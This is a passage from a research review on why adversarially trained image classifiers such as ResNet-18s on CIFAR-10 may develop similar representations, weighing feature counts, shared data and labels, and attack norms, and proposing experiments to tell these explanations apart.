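In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the estimated number of features by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. In a network a quarter as wide, the number did not rise in the deep layers. Across smaller networks too, adversarial training tended to add features when the task was easy for the network's size and remove them when it was hard. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the autoencoder and are better for comparing networks than for counting features.

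The rise in features is a problem for the idea that robust networks converge because they have fewer features. Nanda and colleagues studied the same combination, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and found that two robust networks shared nearly all their invariances at the penultimate layer. If adversarial training had the same effect on those networks, they became more alike while gaining features, presumably because both learned similar features from the data.

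Cianfarani and colleagues found that robust networks of different widths differed mainly in their deep layers. Bereska and colleagues' results may also explain this finding, because adversarial training adds features in those layers and adds more of them in wider networks. The deep layers would then be more alike in networks of equal width than in networks of different widths. Nobody has tested this explanation, and memorised training images could also make the deep layers differ.

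### Shared pictures and shared labels

Robustness may have less to do with convergence than it seems, and networks may be similar because they learned the same task from the same images. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (ICML 2026) found that networks that shared more training data or more of their task tended to be more similar. The evidence was clear for image and text classifiers, and weaker for generative language models. Adversarial attacks also transferred more easily between vision networks that were more similar.

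*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers separated the effects of data and task. To vary the data, they trained pairs of networks on sets that shared anywhere from none to all of their pictures. To vary only the task, they used the same pictures, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and changed the labels. One network might learn to name shapes and the other digits, or both might learn to name shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose as the labels had more in common.

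They then calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. It was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for task alone and 0.747 when both varied together. This ranking needs some caution because mutual information ignores direction, so it also increases when similarity falls as overlap grows. This happened when data and task varied together on CIFAR-100 and another set of small photographs, where networks with fewer classes in common had more similar representations of test pictures. The task-only figure also comes from a single artificial dataset, in which labels with more in common also meant more classes, from 8 or 10 up to 800. A more demanding task may therefore have caused part of the rise in similarity.

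Shared data and labels probably explain much of the similarity between any two classifiers. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, the pattern of interference between CIFAR-10 classes had a correlation of at least 0.80 across random initialisations, even without adversarial training. But in the comparisons by Jones and by Klabunde and colleagues, the standard networks were trained on the same images and labels as the robust ones, so shared data and labels can't by themselves explain why similarity rises from ε = 0 to ε = 3.

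Shared training data could still be necessary for robust training to make networks more similar. Robust training might make networks rely more on what their training pictures have in common, and so have less effect on networks trained on different pictures. The best evidence against this comes from *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, where adversarial training raised shared invariance even between a CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network. The two datasets are closely related, though, since both consist of tiny photographs from the same larger collection. The ICML study by Li, Vu and colleagues doesn't settle the point either, because it includes no adversarial training and compares only networks of the same architecture.

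Adversarial training also changes the task. A robust network has to correctly label each training picture and every slightly altered version of it, so two robust networks share more requirements than two standard ones. The explanation from shared tasks therefore amounts to the same claim as the one in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, that robust training is a strong constraint.

### A shared attack

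The robust networks in these comparisons may also be alike because researchers made them robust in the same way. All the robust networks that Klabunde and colleagues compared were trained against ℓ2 attacks, and those trained on the full ImageNet all used Salman and colleagues' settings.

Much of the shared code can't explain the trend, for the same reason that shared data can't. The standard networks in Salman and colleagues' set also came from one research group and one training procedure. Beyond this, the robust networks share only the attack, meaning its norm, number of steps and search method.

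The attack norm probably matters. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple task with two overlapping clouds of data points and showed that the distance measure a robust classifier learns combines the shape of the data with the changes the attacker can make. In images, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can turn a single pixel from black to white, so a feature that depends on that pixel alone is useless. The same feature may survive an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained against the two kinds of attack could therefore keep different features, and convergence among ℓ2 networks might partly reflect which features remain useful under ℓ2 attacks.

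Cianfarani and colleagues' comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks suggests that the norm isn't the main cause, though it covers only CIFAR-10 and relies on ordinary CKA. If the kind of attack did matter, a researcher who studied one robust network would learn about robustness to that kind of attack, but perhaps very little about robustness in general.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

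The easiest test would use Elimadi's toy models. A researcher could train many robust models from different random starts and count how many surviving features they share, first with interchangeable features and then with features that differ more and more in strength. This would show how large the differences in strength must be before robust models keep the same features. The researcher could then train a sparse autoencoder jointly on several real networks to look for the same pattern. Bereska and colleagues suggest comparing standard and robust networks in this way to learn whether robust training replaces features or adds variants of existing ones.

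Researchers could test whether the available features are enough to cause convergence by leaving the attack out of training. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary training on pictures inverted through a robust network produces a fairly robust network. Researchers could train several architectures this way, each on pictures inverted through a different robust network so that they don't all inherit the quirks of one. If the resulting networks were about as similar to one another as adversarially trained networks are, the features available in the data would explain most of the convergence. If they were no more alike than standard networks, the attack itself would have to contribute to the convergence.

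Comparing a brittle feature across two standard networks that share it could help decide between the features account and superposition. A researcher would measure how large a change it takes to reverse the feature in each network. If brittleness belongs to the feature, the two changes should be about the same size. If it comes from superposition, the feature should be easier to reverse in the network where it is subject to more interference.

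Testing whether flaws explain the difference requires images that were not optimised for a particular network. One could combine the coarse shapes of one photograph with the fine texture of another, which separates features that normally occur together but should rarely trigger weaknesses specific to one network. If standard networks responded to these images as similarly to one another as robust networks do, then flaws probably caused much of the standard networks' low similarity on inverted images. If they still responded differently, they would be using different features.

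Robust networks might converge because they share training data or an attack, and testing this requires varying both. Pairs of robust networks could train on the same pictures or on separate halves of a dataset, with ℓ2 attacks, ℓ∞ attacks or one of each. Standard pairs with the same split of pictures would provide a baseline. Suppose similarity on inverted images rises from 0.3 for standard pairs to 0.8 for robust pairs that share pictures and an attack. If it still rises to 0.75 with separate pictures and different attacks, neither explains much of the convergence. If it reaches only 0.4 when just the attacks differ, most of the convergence comes from sharing an attack.
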